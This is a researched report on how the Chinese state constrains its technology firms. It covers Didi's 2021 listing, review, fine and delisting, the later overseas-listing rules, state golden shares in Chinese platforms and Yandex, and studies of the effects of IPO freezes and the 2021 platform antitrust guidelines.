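Didi began trading in New York on 30 June 2021 after raising $4.4 billion at $14 a share, and the market valued it at about $80 billion. The Star's *Didi Global plans to delist from New York, seek listing in Hong Kong* (2021) reports that Chinese authorities had asked the company to delay the listing while they reviewed its data practices. The Wall Street Journal reported that regulators only suggested a delay. No written order to wait has become public.

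On 2 July the CAC's Cybersecurity Review Office opened a review of Didi and barred it from signing up new users in China. On 4 and 9 July the CAC announced that 26 of Didi's apps collected personal information illegally, and app stores took them down. People who already had the main app could still use it, so Didi kept operating but could not replace customers who left. According to the South China Morning Post, the police and state security ministries joined the CAC's on-site investigation that month.

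In December 2021 Didi said it would leave New York and seek a listing in Hong Kong. By March 2022 that plan had stalled. The Standard's *Didi shares slump after report on suspension of HK listing plans*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the CAC had told Didi's executives their proposals for preventing data leaks were inadequate.

Didi then asked its shareholders to approve leaving New York without another listing in place. In a May 2022 filing quoted by PYMNTS, it said that it could not complete the review, restore its 26 apps or sign up new users unless it delisted. The resolution also ruled out any other listing until the delisting was complete, according to DiDi Global's *DiDi Announces Results of Extraordinary General Meeting* (2022). Reuters' *China's Didi faces rocky path to growth after winning U.S. delisting nod* reports that 96% voted in favour. Didi was then worth about $7.2 billion,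 91% less than at its listing. TechNode's *Chinese ride hailing giant Didi delisted from NYSE* (2022) reports that Didi's shares moved on 13 June to the over-the-counter market, where brokers trade with each other outside an exchange.

Some of that loss would have happened anyway. If Didi had fallen by the 60% to 75% that Zhang estimated for companies caught in the crackdown, it would have been worth

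$80bn × 0.25 = $20bn to $80bn × 0.40 = $32bn.

That range exceeds $7.2 billion by $13 billion to $25 billion. The difference is only a rough measure of what the review cost shareholders, because Zhang's figure covers other companies over a slightly different period. Even the low end is about three times what Didi raised.

On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), and fined Cheng and Didi's president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022) puts the company's fine at more than 4% of annual revenue, close to the legal maximum of 5%. The law that set this maximum took effect in November 2021, four months after the listing, but the CAC applied it on the ground that Didi's violations had continued after that date.

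### Data abuses or defiance

The CAC's announcement, translated by Webster (2022) for Stanford University's DigiChina project, lists 16 violations going back to 2015. Didi had taken nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums, collected facial recognition data on 107 million passengers, and stored 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers without encryption. The CAC counted 64.7 billion items of illegally handled personal information, of which 54 billion were analyses of where passengers meant to travel, made without clearly telling them. Those analyses were a much milder offence than copying photos, but the other violations would have troubled a privacy regulator in most countries.

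In the announcement, the CAC doesn't mention the listing, but it accuses Didi of refusing to carry out regulators' clear requirements and of "feigning compliance", which could refer to the request for a delay or to orders about data. The CAC also said it had found data activities that seriously affected national security, but it withheld the details, saying the law required secrecy, so outsiders cannot check this most serious accusation.

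The CAC's privacy concerns alone would hardly have required Didi to leave the New York Stock Exchange. Officials may have feared that the listing gave American authorities a way to get Didi's data, for instance through its auditor. Delisting did little to reduce any exposure the listing had created, at least in the first few years, because Didi still files annual reports with the SEC and American regulators can still ask to inspect its auditor's work.

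Bird & Bird's *Cybersecurity China* notes that the CAC also opened reviews that July of Full Truck Alliance, which matches truckers with cargo, and Kanzhun, which runs a recruitment app. Both had listed in the United States the month before. They began signing up users again in June 2022 and kept their American listings. The timing suggests that the CAC was reacting to foreign listings by companies with a lot of data. It may have treated Didi more harshly because Didi refused to delay its listing, though Didi's records of where people travel were also more sensitive.

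In the same announcement, a CAC official promised to publicise typical cases and "let each case be a warning". In *PRC Tech Firms Practice Proactive Alignment*, Nye and Sun (2026) argue that other companies learned from Didi's fine what can happen to firms that go against the state. They don't measure that effect, but the CAC's statement shows that it was at least intended.

### Didi after the review

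Didi resumed sign-ups on 16 January 2023, a year and a half after the CAC had stopped them. The business survived the review, and its revenue grew from 192 billion yuan in 2023 to 227 billion in 2025. Cheng is still chairman and chief executive, whereas Ma gave up control of Ant. Liu stepped down as president in May 2024 and became chief people officer. The company has expanded in Brazil and Mexico and says it will keep increasing its spending on self-driving cars. Beijing favours this technology, but a ride-hailing company also has its own reasons to want it.

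American shareholders sued over the 2021 listing, saying that Didi had hidden the regulators' warnings from them. Didi set aside 5.3 billion yuan ($740 million) for the case in the second quarter of 2025. Together with the fine, this comes to about $1.94 billion, or 44% of what Didi raised in New York. According to BamSEC's *DiDi Global Inc*, Didi's shares stood at $3.94 on 24 March 2026, 72% below the offer price.

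Didi still wants a Hong Kong listing but has never set a formal timeline, according to The Edge Singapore. If it applies, it will need clearance under rules that did not exist in 2021. These rules expressly cover companies that relist after a delisting has moved their shares to over-the-counter trading.

### The security review

The CAC published a draft of the first new rule on 10 July 2021, eight days after it opened the review of Didi. The final version, the revised Cybersecurity Review Measures, took effect on 15 February 2022. It requires online platforms that hold personal information on more than one million users to apply for a security review before they list in a foreign country. Almost any successful consumer app in China passes that threshold. Hong Kong does not count as a foreign country, so the rule makes listing there easier than listing in New York. Zhang points out that the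 reviews also make mainland exchanges more attractive.

The reviewers ask whether a listing could let foreign governments influence, control or misuse important data, large amounts of personal information, or critical infrastructure. The Cybersecurity Review Office has 10 working days to decide whether a review is necessary and up to 45 for a first assessment. The 13 agencies behind the process, which include the state security ministry and the CSRC, then have 15 to comment. If they disagree, a special review normally takes up to 90 more:

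10 + 45 + 15 + 90 = 160 working days

The review can take more than seven months. Officials can extend the special review in complicated cases, with no stated limit. The time a company spends supplying more documents does not count toward the total.

### The filing rules of 2023

The second rule, the China Securities Regulatory Commission's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Overseas Securities Offering and Listing* (2023), covers companies in every industry. It took effect on 31 March 2023 and applies to any listing outside the mainland, including in Hong Kong. In the accompanying notes, the CSRC complained, without naming Didi, that some companies had deliberately got round regulation to list abroad and in some cases had endangered national security.

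A company can no longer avoid China's overseas listing rules by using a Cayman parent. The CSRC treats a foreign-registered company as Chinese if more than half of its revenue, profit, total assets or net assets comes from Chinese businesses and it is mainly run from China or by Chinese executives. In unclear cases, the CSRC gives more weight to substance than to form. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China introduces new filing regime for overseas securities offerings and listings* (2023) notes that the rules expressly cover structures held together by contracts, such as Didi's.

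The company must file a report, a legal opinion and details of its shareholders. The measures bar a listing on any of five grounds:

- A law or other state rule expressly forbids it.
- The responsible ministry finds that it may endanger national security.
- The company or the people who control it have committed corruption or certain other economic crimes in the past three years.
- The company is under formal investigation for a suspected crime or major violation, and the investigators have not reached a conclusion.
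- There is a major dispute over who owns the controlling shareholder's stake.

The two procedures fit together as follows:

| | Security review (2022) | CSRC filing (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who applies | Platforms with data on over 1 million users | Any company whose business is mainly in China |
| When | Before applying to list abroad | Within 3 working days after applying |
| Who can object | 13 agencies | The CSRC, which may consult ministries |
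| Time limit | About 160 working days, extendable | 20 working days, with pauses |

The CSRC's 20-day review period starts only when the company's file is complete. The CSRC has five working days to ask for missing documents and the company has 30 to supply them, and this time does not count toward the 20 days. The count also pauses while the CSRC asks other ministries whether one of the five grounds applies, and the measures set no deadline for the ministries to answer.

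A company that skips the procedure faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan. Didi's fine was 800 times the maximum, so this penalty alone would hardly deter a company about to raise billions. The serious threat is still that regulators will order app stores in China to remove the company's apps, as they did with Didi's.

### Discretion in a legal form

The rules settled whether a company needs clearance to list overseas, an uncertainty that had hurt Didi. A founder who gets a hint from the CAC today knows that the listing cannot lawfully go ahead without a review. The filing system may well be an improvement for companies in uncontroversial businesses, since it sets a short deadline and requires the CSRC to publish completed filings. The CSRC describes the change as a move from licensing to filing that makes the system more transparent and predictable.

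For a company that officials distrust, the main change is that they can now act before it sells its shares. In 2021 they could punish Didi only after it had done so. They can now block a listing on national security grounds, for which there is no published test, or by opening an investigation into a major violation. An investigation blocks the listing until the agency reaches a conclusion, which took a year in Didi's case. The measures set out no procedure for refusing a filing or for appealing, so a company whose filing stalls may never get a decision it can challenge.

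The measures also affect what companies promise and what they tell investors. Ministries can require a company to change its practices, make formal commitments or sell parts of its business to remove a security concern. Banks and lawyers may not misrepresent or disparage China's laws, policies, business environment or courts in listing documents. Foreign investors therefore learn about political risk from advisers whom the CSRC can punish for describing it too harshly. Companies can still give plain warnings, as Didi does in its latest report, where it says the government could hinder its share sales or make its securities worthless.

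### What happened to listings abroad

Chinese companies kept listing in the United States. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, counted 248 of them on the main American exchanges in May 2021 and 286 in March 2025, while their combined market value fell from $2.1 trillion to $1.1 trillion. The 48 companies that listed between January 2024 and March 2025 raised $2.1 billion in total, less than half of what Didi raised alone.

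That pattern fits rules that deter large companies with a lot of data, but the Chinese rules were not the only cause. Share prices fell, and several large state-owned companies left New York in 2022. American policy also discouraged listings. A 2020 law threatened to end trading in the shares of companies whose auditors American inspectors could not examine, and from July 2021 the SEC demanded fuller disclosure from Chinese companies with offshore parents.

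The strongest evidence that regulators kept their discretion came in 2026. *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* (Li, 2026) reported that by June, tighter scrutiny of foreign capital was forcing more companies to unwind their offshore structures. On 21 November, AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026) reported that the CSRC had told some law firms it would not approve plans by young red-chip companies to list outside the mainland. Red-chip companies are registered abroad and control businesses in China. The 2023 measures provide for these listings, so if the report is right, the CSRC blocked them through conversations with lawyers, much as it reportedly paused mainland IPOs that month through conversations with banks.

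Two days later, Lianhe Zaobao's *北京收紧红筹企业境外上市监管* (2026) reported that some Chinese companies planning to list in Singapore were already switching to direct listings, in which the mainland company itself sells the shares. Chinese company law governs such a company directly, with no foreign parent in between.

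## Small state shareholdings with special rights: ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Yandex

Under the rules that followed Didi's listing, Chinese officials can stop a company from selling shares abroad. A golden share, which is a small shareholding with special rights such as a veto or a board seat, also gives them influence over the company between share sales. A government can hold one without buying the company or paying much.

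### How 1% can carry a veto

A shareholder with 1% of a company normally loses any vote on which the other 99% disagree. The company's charter can change this by requiring the small shareholder's consent for certain decisions, such as selling a database or appointing an editor. A board seat gives the state less power, because on a board of three the other two directors can outvote the state's. But the state's director sees the company's plans before outsiders do, and can object while there is still time to change them.

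Chinese officials call these stakes "special management shares". When Xi Jinping included the idea in a 2013 reform agenda, the state planned to sell its majority holdings in media companies to private investors and keep a small share to retain some control, according to *China's New Way to Control Its Biggest Companies* (Wei, 2023). By 2016 officials were instead discussing having private online media companies hand over shares in return for licences to expand. That year the media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content.

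In May 2017 the CAC ordered online news services to adopt the system, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024). The same year, the CAC set up the China Internet Investment Fund with the finance ministry. The fund started with 30 billion yuan, according to the Asian technology news site KrASIA.

The United States has used the same tool. When it approved the takeover of US Steel by Japan's Nippon Steel in June 2025, it took a golden share that lets the president veto steps such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. That August it agreed to take about 10% of the chip maker Intel, without a board seat, and by August 2026 it held stakes in dozens of companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *The updated list of Trump ownership stakes in private companies* (2026).

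### The stakes in Chinese platforms

The best-documented Chinese case is Weibo, a service similar to Twitter, because the company had to describe the deal when it applied to list in Hong Kong in 2021. According to *History and Corporate Structure*, a chapter of Weibo's draft listing document, a state-backed investor paid 10.7 million yuan in April 2020 for 1% of Beijing Weimeng, the unit that holds Weibo's operating licences. The investor, which belongs to the China Internet Investment Fund, appoints one of Weimeng's three directors and can veto certain content decisions and some of Weimeng's future fundraising. The fundraising veto works like a limited veto over listings, but a shareholder holds it and it covers only one subsidiary.

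Weibo, like Didi, uses an offshore holding structure. Four employees hold the other 99% of Weimeng, and they have given Weibo their voting rights and pledged their shares to it. The state investor has made no such agreement, so Weibo cannot buy it out or vote its shares. Weibo still listed the investor as a shareholder in its annual report of April 2026.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese version Douyin, sold a similar stake on 30 April 2021, the month regulators fined Alibaba. The buyer belonged to the internet fund, the national broadcaster and the Beijing city government's investment arm, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). Yang and Goh (2021) reported that it took 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, which held some of the licences for Douyin and the news app Toutiao. ByteDance negotiated to keep the state out of the global holding company that owned TikTok.

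According to deal documents obtained by the Financial Times, the state investors paid 2 million yuan and could nominate one of the unit's three directors. They chose Wu Shugang, a Party official who had run the CAC division that supervises online commentary. Wu could vote on investment plans, mergers, profits, and the choice and pay of the group's top three executives. The other two directors could outvote Wu on some of these matters, but appointing or dismissing the editor-in-chief, who acts as chief censor, required Wu's approval. Wu could also chair a content safety committee or choose its chair.

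Alibaba and Tencent followed. An Alibaba unit sold such a stake in January 2023, the month Ma gave up control of Ant. Two people involved in the deal told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control of content on Alibaba's video site Youku and its UCWeb browser. Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, tried to negotiate who the buyer would be. One person close to the company said it wanted a state body from its home city of Shenzhen instead of the Beijing fund that had bought into its rivals. That October, a company owned by the Beijing fund bought the stake, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

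| Company | Unit that sold 1% | Date | Price (yuan) | Rights on record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng | April 2020 | 10.7m | One of three directors; vetoes over some content decisions and financings |
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology | April 2021 | 2m | One of three directors; approval of the editor-in-chief; say over the content safety committee |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | Beijing Kuaishou Technology | October 2022 | 1.01m | A director; the company denies that the state has a veto |
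| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao | January 2023 | Unknown | A director |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue | October 2023 | 0.6m | Unknown |

The four known prices add up to

10.7m + 2m + 1.01m + 0.6m = 14.31m yuan,

or about $2 million, which is less than a thousandth of Alibaba's antitrust fine. None of these companies needed the money.

ByteDance obtained licences for its social media apps, and told the Wall Street Journal that its Chinese unit had to adopt the arrangement to get them. Kuaishou's unit also holds broadcasting licences, according to the South China Morning Post. Wei writes that a company has little choice when a state body asks for such a stake, because selling is crucial to staying in business. Neither Alibaba nor Tencent has publicly explained what it received.

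### What the state's directors have changed

There is no publicly known case of a state director vetoing an investment or blocking a post at any of the five companies, but this is only weak evidence that the directors have no influence. An editor-in-chief who needs Wu's approval to get and keep the job has good reason to remove a questionable video without being told to, and such a decision leaves no trace in company records.

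The state's stake probably has a modest effect on content, because the platforms already had to censor. The CAC could remove an app from the stores, as it did with Didi's, whether or not the state owned a share. The stake also gives the state a supervisor who can step in earlier and more quietly.

TikTok's algorithm offers a better test. People involved in policy discussions told Wei that Beijing bought the ByteDance stake partly to prevent a sale or transfer of the algorithm. By 2023 the state's director was an official from the CAC bureau that oversees data security and algorithms. In January 2026 ByteDance gave up majority ownership of TikTok's American business to investors led by the software company Oracle. According to Legis1, ByteDance kept the algorithm and licenses it to the new joint venture.

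Beijing got what it wanted, but the golden share isn't needed to explain why. Nye and Sun point to China's technology export rules, which would have bound ByteDance even without a state shareholder. ByteDance also says the Chinese unit has no say in its global operations. The state's director may still have told ByteDance what Beijing would tolerate, but officials had plenty of other ways to do that.

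One visible effect of the stake was that ByteDance renamed the unit Beijing Douyin Information Service in 2022. Two people briefed on the matter said executives wanted to distance Wu and the Chinese business from the company's products abroad. ByteDance had sold the share to keep its Chinese licences, and the sale gave American politicians another reason to distrust TikTok.

The stakes have not given the state control of business strategy. Alibaba fought its 2025 delivery price war against regulators' wishes, two years after an official apparently joined the board of one of its units. But the buyers designed the stake to influence streaming and browsing, so it was unlikely to stop a price war over food delivery.

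### Party committees and charter clauses

The Communist Party also has cells inside companies, including 1.6 million in private companies in 2023, according to official figures reported by Kai von Carnap of the University of Trier. Experts estimate that nearly all technology companies have one, though this presumably excludes start-ups with too few Party members to form a cell. The cells teach ideology, monitor loyalty and check that the company follows regulations. Some also influence executives' decisions or help the company obtain state capital.

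A Party cell can meet for years without any formal power over the business. The Party began seeking such power in 2015 through a policy called party-building, under which it told state-owned companies to write the Party into their charters. In *Party Building or Noisy Signaling*, Lin and Milhaupt (2021) studied which companies complied. They used a web crawler to search the 2015 to 2018 disclosures of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, and checked the results by hand. They then coded each charter against ten clauses in a template from the state's asset regulator.

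Some of the clauses are symbolic, such as a promise to follow the Party's constitution. Others require the board to consult the Party committee before major decisions, or let the Party nominate directors and managers. About 30% of the companies had adopted at least one clause by the end of 2018:

| | State-owned | Private |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies in the sample | 1,008 | 2,438 |
| Adopted any clause | 90% | 6% |
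| **Share of adopters whose charter** | | |
| follows the Party's constitution | 99% | 97% |
| makes the board consult the Party committee first | 74% | 37% |
| lets the Party nominate directors and managers | 66% | 23% |
| makes the chairman Party secretary as well | 34% | 5% |

The policy did not apply to private companies, and Lin and Milhaupt found no public statement from those years suggesting that they should follow it. The Party first called on private companies to do so in December 2019. The 6% that followed the policy therefore did so before anyone publicly asked them to, which Nye and Sun call proactive alignment. Few of these companies gave up much. About 53 of them (37%) agreed to consult the Party committee, or 2% of the private companies in the sample.

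Lin and Milhaupt ask whether the clauses give the Party control or only let companies signal loyalty. For private companies, their results point mostly to signalling. A private company with a former official as a director or chief executive was nearly 3 percentage points more likely to adopt the clauses, a large difference given the average of 6%. These connections, however, had only a weak effect on which clauses a company chose. Companies in which the state owned more shares were also more likely to adopt, and they accepted more of the clauses on personnel, which looks more like control.

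Officials seem to have wanted the policy to be more than a gesture at state-owned companies. A charter change needs the votes of two thirds of the shares, and in January 2017 a Tianjin property developer failed to get them. The regulator then suspended such votes at companies where the state held less than two thirds. The developer held a second vote in May, and the change passed almost unanimously.

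State-owned companies with large outside shareholders were less likely to adopt any clause. Those that also had a listing in Hong Kong or abroad were just as likely to adopt, but they accepted about 1.2 fewer of the ten clauses than other adopters. If foreign shareholders caused that gap, a foreign listing gives a company some protection against political demands, and Beijing's tighter control of such listings removes some of that protection. But the study shows only a correlation, and companies that list abroad differ from others in many ways.

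The results are little direct evidence about the platforms. ByteDance has no listing, and Alibaba and Tencent list outside the mainland, so none of them was in the sample. Listed information technology companies had one of the lowest adoption rates of any industry, at 16%. The study also counts only what charters contain, and a Party secretary may have influence that no charter mentions.

Wei, citing Lin and Milhaupt's later research, reports that about 37% of mainland-listed companies had such clauses in 2022. The comparable figure for 2018 was 30%. Her article instead uses 6%, the 2018 rate for private companies alone, which makes the rise look much larger than it was.

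### Yandex, 2009 to 2024

Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine, has had a golden share since 2009. Its parent company was Dutch and listed in New York. The state-controlled bank Sberbank held the first golden share, which could block any single investor from acquiring more than 25% of the company. Stanovaya (2019), in *Yandex Is Safe for Now, but Kremlin Compromise Is Fragile*, writes that Yandex was forced to sell the share, and that the share protected it from the merger plans of Alisher Usmanov, a businessman who acted for Vladimir Putin.

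Sberbank's share did not protect Yandex from the state. In 2014 Putin hinted that Americans were secretly influencing the company. Yandex removed material critical of the government from some of its services, although the share gave Sberbank no power over content. Politicians with ties to the security services kept accusing Yandex of helping the opposition.

In July 2019 Anton Gorelkin, a member of parliament from the ruling party, proposed a law to limit foreign ownership of important internet companies to 20%. Stanovaya calls the bill an ultimatum, because Yandex could hardly have operated in Russia under it. In October, rumours that the Kremlin supported the limit cut Yandex's value by a fifth in one day (Cordell 2019, *Yandex Proposes Sweeping Restructure to Allay Government Concerns*). Yandex was worth about $11 billion that November, so the fall cost shareholders roughly $2 billion.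 A later draft raised the limit to 49%, which would have left the existing shareholders in place (bne IntelliNews, *Yandex sets up NGO to hold its golden share*).

Yandex announced a compromise on 18 November. A new Public Interest Foundation would take over the golden share, which Sberbank gave up for €1, as reported in bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Sberbank accepts Yandex restructuring, to sell golden share for €1* (2019). The foundation's powers went well beyond Sberbank's:

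- It could stop any investor from building up more than 10% of Yandex.
- It could veto deals that transferred important intellectual property or Russian users' data.
- It could block agreements with foreign governments.
- It could name two of Yandex's directors.

Yandex's executives had three of the 11 seats on the foundation's own board. State-affiliated universities and business groups held most of the others. The first two directors the foundation was due to nominate were the deputy head of a presidential academy and the head of a state-owned investment bank.

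Gorelkin withdrew his bill within hours. The proposal and a rumour had been enough to change who could veto Yandex's deals, without the bill becoming law. Yandex's shares rose 7% that morning, to above their level before the rumour, though the company had also announced a $300 million share buyback.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 disrupted the arrangement. Nasdaq halted trading in Yandex's shares. The European Union sanctioned two Yandex leaders, including Arkady Volozh, the founder and chief executive, who then stepped down. The EU objected partly to Yandex's role in promoting state media. Since 2017 Russian law had made large news aggregators responsible for the accuracy of stories that did not come from registered media, so Yandex's news service showed only stories from registered outlets.

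That September Yandex sold the news service, its blogging platform Zen and its home page to VK, a state-controlled social media group, in exchange for a food delivery business. VK's chief executive is the son of Sergey Kiriyenko, the Kremlin official who had mediated in the 2019 talks. The sale gave the Kremlin what the security services had wanted for years, but Yandex also had its own reasons to sell, since the news service had become a liability in Russia and abroad. There is no public sign that the foundation used its golden share to force the sale, and the foundation's published powers did not cover news.

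In February 2024 the Dutch parent agreed to sell its Russian businesses, which made up most of the group, to a consortium of managers and Russian investors for 475 billion roubles, about $5.2 billion. Russia required sellers from countries it called unfriendly to accept no more than half of the market value. The businesses were therefore worth at least

475bn ÷ 0.5 = 950bn roubles,

and the shareholders gave up at least $5.2 billion, more than twice the loss on that one day in October 2019. The discount came from a general rule for foreign sellers and would have applied without any golden share. The foundation kept its role, with a golden share in the new Russian holding company, according to Interfax's *Public Interest Foundation to remain owner of 'golden share' in Russian Yandex*. A managers' fund received a second special share with vetoes of its own.

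### Whether the shares protect the company

Volozh presented the 2019 deal as a benefit to Yandex. According to ITMO News, he called the foundation's share "golden share 2.0", a guarantee that neither a foreign investor nor a Russian business group would buy the company. The recovery in the share price suggests that investors also preferred the veto to a law whose terms they didn't know.

A similar argument exists for China. ThinkTankWeekly's *China's Private Sector Pivot* (2026), which summarises a Foreign Affairs article, describes golden shares and Party cells as parts of a managed system that has replaced sudden crackdowns and gives favoured technology companies more stability. Zhang's account of Chinese regulation offers a reason this might work. If leaders overreact because they hear about problems late, an official on the board could warn both them and the company much earlier.

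The companies' experience supports only part of this. ByteDance benefited by keeping its licences and keeping Douyin running. But in December 2021 the CAC fined Weibo 3 million yuan over illegal content, 20 months after the fund the CAC had helped set up bought its stake in Weibo. Nye and Sun also doubt that tools such as golden shares explain much of how Chinese companies now behave. They put more weight on the state's control of resources that companies need, such as subsidised computing power.

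The Russian state had created most of the danger that the 2019 share removed. Yandex accepted permanent vetoes in exchange for the withdrawal of a bill that Gorelkin said he would revise and bring back. Stanovaya predicted that month that the compromise was unlikely to survive another attack. It lasted 27 months, until the invasion, and the break-up then left most of Yandex under Russian ownership at half price. Volozh's guarantee held in one respect, since no foreign investor bought the company.

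## Measured effects of IPO freezes and the 2021 platform rules

The histories of Ant, Didi and Yandex do not show what would have happened to each company if officials had left it alone. To find that out, researchers compare companies that were similar until a government action affected some of them and not others. If the two groups then diverge, the action is the likely cause. China's IPO freezes suit this method well because a few weeks' difference in the queue could decide whether a freeze affected a company.

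### Companies caught by a freeze

Cong and Howell sorted companies by the date the CSRC approved them, not by how long they waited to list. Comparing quick and slow listings would mislead, because a company may wait longer when officials find something wrong with it. The sample was the 350 companies approved in the 12 months before either of two freezes, which ran from September 2008 to July 2009 and from October 2012 to January 2014.

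An approved company normally needed two to five months to sell its shares and start trading, so companies approved early in those 12 months listed before the freeze, while those approved late were delayed by it. The cutoff dates between the two groups were 5 June 2008 and 24 April 2012. The 118 companies approved early waited 3.2 months on average, and the 232 approved late waited 16.3 months.

Companies had little control over whether a freeze delayed their listing, because they had applied years earlier and the CSRC gave no warning. In October 2012 it stopped holding its weekly review meetings, and the financial press at first expected a short pause. Cong and Howell also checked whether well-connected companies jumped the queue after approval, and found that companies listed in almost exactly the order the CSRC had approved them. Two years before listing, the delayed companies and the others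 had similar finances and patent records.

In the year after approval, the delayed companies filed 28% fewer applications for Chinese invention patents than the others. The estimated loss in one statistical model was 1.7 applications, compared with a sample average of about five per company. The delayed companies also received 20% fewer patents, and later patents cited their work 36% to 46% less often, depending on the model.

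The gap outlasted the freezes. In the third year after approval, the delayed companies that had listed filed 23% fewer applications than the others. For the fourth year, Cong and Howell put the gap at 18% in the introduction to their 2020 working paper and 16% in the detailed results. SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, uses 18% in *Government Interventions in Initial Public Offerings and Firm Innovation in China*, its summary of the article published in 2021.

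Cong and Howell estimate that the delayed companies would need 7.7 years to catch up. The calculation works if their applications grow by 2.15% a year from a starting point 28% below the others, whose applications shrink by 2.11% a year:

0.72 × 1.0215^t = 0.9789^t, so t ≈ 7.7 years.

A footnote in the working paper gives the two growth rates the other way round, and at those rates the gap would never close. The 7.7-year figure is an extrapolation in any case, because the researchers followed the companies for only a few years.

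While they waited, the delayed companies also borrowed more, bought less plant and equipment, and earned lower margins on their sales, but these effects were shorter-lived and faded after the companies listed. A company can buy a machine a year late, but a research team that stops work may lose people and fall behind rivals.

To check whether something other than the freezes had caused the patent gap, Cong and Howell ran placebo tests, which look for a similar gap where there was no freeze. They recalculated each company's wait without the freeze months, so that a 13-month wait with nine months of freeze counted as four, and found that the remaining differences had no effect on patents. Waiting times also made no difference among companies approved at other times. The delayed companies had not patented less in the years before approval, either.

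Patents are an imperfect measure of research because some inventions are never patented and some patents protect nothing of value. Still, the drop in citations suggests that the delayed companies lost more than trivial filings. Cong and Howell also looked at research spending, but judged the data poor. In those data, the delayed companies spent a smaller share of their assets on research after listing, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

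The CSRC also stopped every listing during the freezes, whatever a company had said or done, so no company could have shortened its wait by praising the regulator. The 28% figure measures how an uncertain delay affects research, not whether companies obey. A company that officials single out might suffer more, because it also has to guess what would satisfy them. It might also move its research towards projects that officials like, which a count of patents would not show.

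### Uncertainty or lack of money

A company stuck in an IPO freeze goes without the proceeds of its listing and doesn't know when they will come. If the harm comes from uncertainty, a government could remove much of that uncertainty by announcing an end date, but a company harmed by the lack of money needs another source of funds.

Cong and Howell think uncertainty hurt companies more than a shortage of money did, because the companies with the most trouble raising money were not hit hardest. State-owned companies, which borrow easily, fared no better than private ones. Small and young companies, which usually struggle to raise money, did no worse than large and old ones. Companies backed by venture capital or private equity could have gone back to those investors, yet their patent output fell more than that of other companies. Patent output also fell more at companies that spent heavily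 on research, as expected if uncertainty made it worth waiting to invest.

They also suggest that the experience made managers more cautious. Companies that changed their chief executive between approval and listing patented more afterwards than delayed companies that kept theirs. But boards choose when to replace a chief executive, so the companies that made a change may have differed in other ways.

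The argument that uncertainty caused the harm has some gaps. Contractual listing deadlines may have made the freezes worse for companies with outside investors. The placebo tests compare ordinary waits of a few months, so they cannot show how a 16-month wait would affect a company that knew the end date from the start. The CSRC also required three years of profits before a listing at that time, so the sample contains no companies that were still losing money, as many AI developers are.

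*Equity financing constraints and R&D investments* (Cui and Yang, 2018) compares companies affected by an IPO suspension with companies that weren't, and measures research spending directly. The affected companies cut research spending, and the cuts were concentrated in industries that depend on outside finance. These cuts are evidence that money matters, and they make it less likely that the drop in patents merely reflects a change in what companies chose to patent.

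Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Equity Financing and Exports*, studied refusal instead of delay. Under the old merit system, a seven-member committee voted on each application after a review that averaged three years, and rejected about 15% of the companies that reached a vote. The researchers used customs records from 2000 to 2016 to follow more than 900 manufacturers. They left out companies rejected over doubts about future revenue or profit, since those might have exported less anyway. The exports of approved and rejected companies followed nearly identical trends until the vote. Over the next six years, the approved companies' exports rose by more than 6% a year relative to those of the rejected companies, an estimated total of roughly 37%.

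The approved companies gained mostly by selling new products in new countries. They also filed more patents and spent more on selling, while their spending on plant and equipment rose only modestly. The gains were largest among companies with little debt and plenty of cash. A shortage of cash or credit can't explain that pattern, nor can uncertainty about listing, because rejected companies knew the outcome of their applications. The most likely explanation is that shareholders will fund risky projects that banks won't, even at companies to which banks would readily lend. That would also explain why the delayed companies in Cong and Howell's sample borrowed more but did less research.

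### Start-ups near the big platforms

China's antitrust guidelines for platforms took effect on 7 February 2021. They limited exclusive deals with merchants, unfair price differences, favouring a platform's own products, and acquisitions of smaller companies. The guidelines were part of the campaign that began with Ant, though they were not directly about listings. Officials hoped that restraining the giants would make room for newcomers.

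*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, summarises their test of that hope, which *Management Science* published in 2025. The researchers chose six platform companies, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan and JD. They identified 41 industries, including online shopping, games and logistics, in which one of the six operated or had backed a leading company, and compared them with 127 others. They counted monthly venture investments and new companies in each industry from February 2020 to January 2022. They excluded the six platforms' own investments, so a drop could not simply mean that Tencent and Alibaba had stopped investing.

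Many things changed between 2020 and 2021, so a before-and-after comparison of the 41 industries alone would prove little. The researchers used the 127 others to estimate what would have happened without the guidelines, and subtracted their change from that of the exposed industries. Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences design. The averages in an earlier draft, Rong, Sokol and colleagues (2023), *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, show how it works:

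| Monthly average per industry | Year before | Year after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investments, 41 exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −0.35 |
| Investments, 127 other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +1.34 |
| New companies, 41 exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −3.01 |
| New companies, 127 other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −1.91 |

The difference between the changes is

−0.35 − 1.34 = −1.69 investments

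and

−3.01 − (−1.91) = −1.10 new companies

per industry per month. After adjusting for lasting differences between industries and for the time of year, the published study puts the relative fall at 22.66% for investments and 17.37% for new companies. Early-stage funding accounted for most of the drop.

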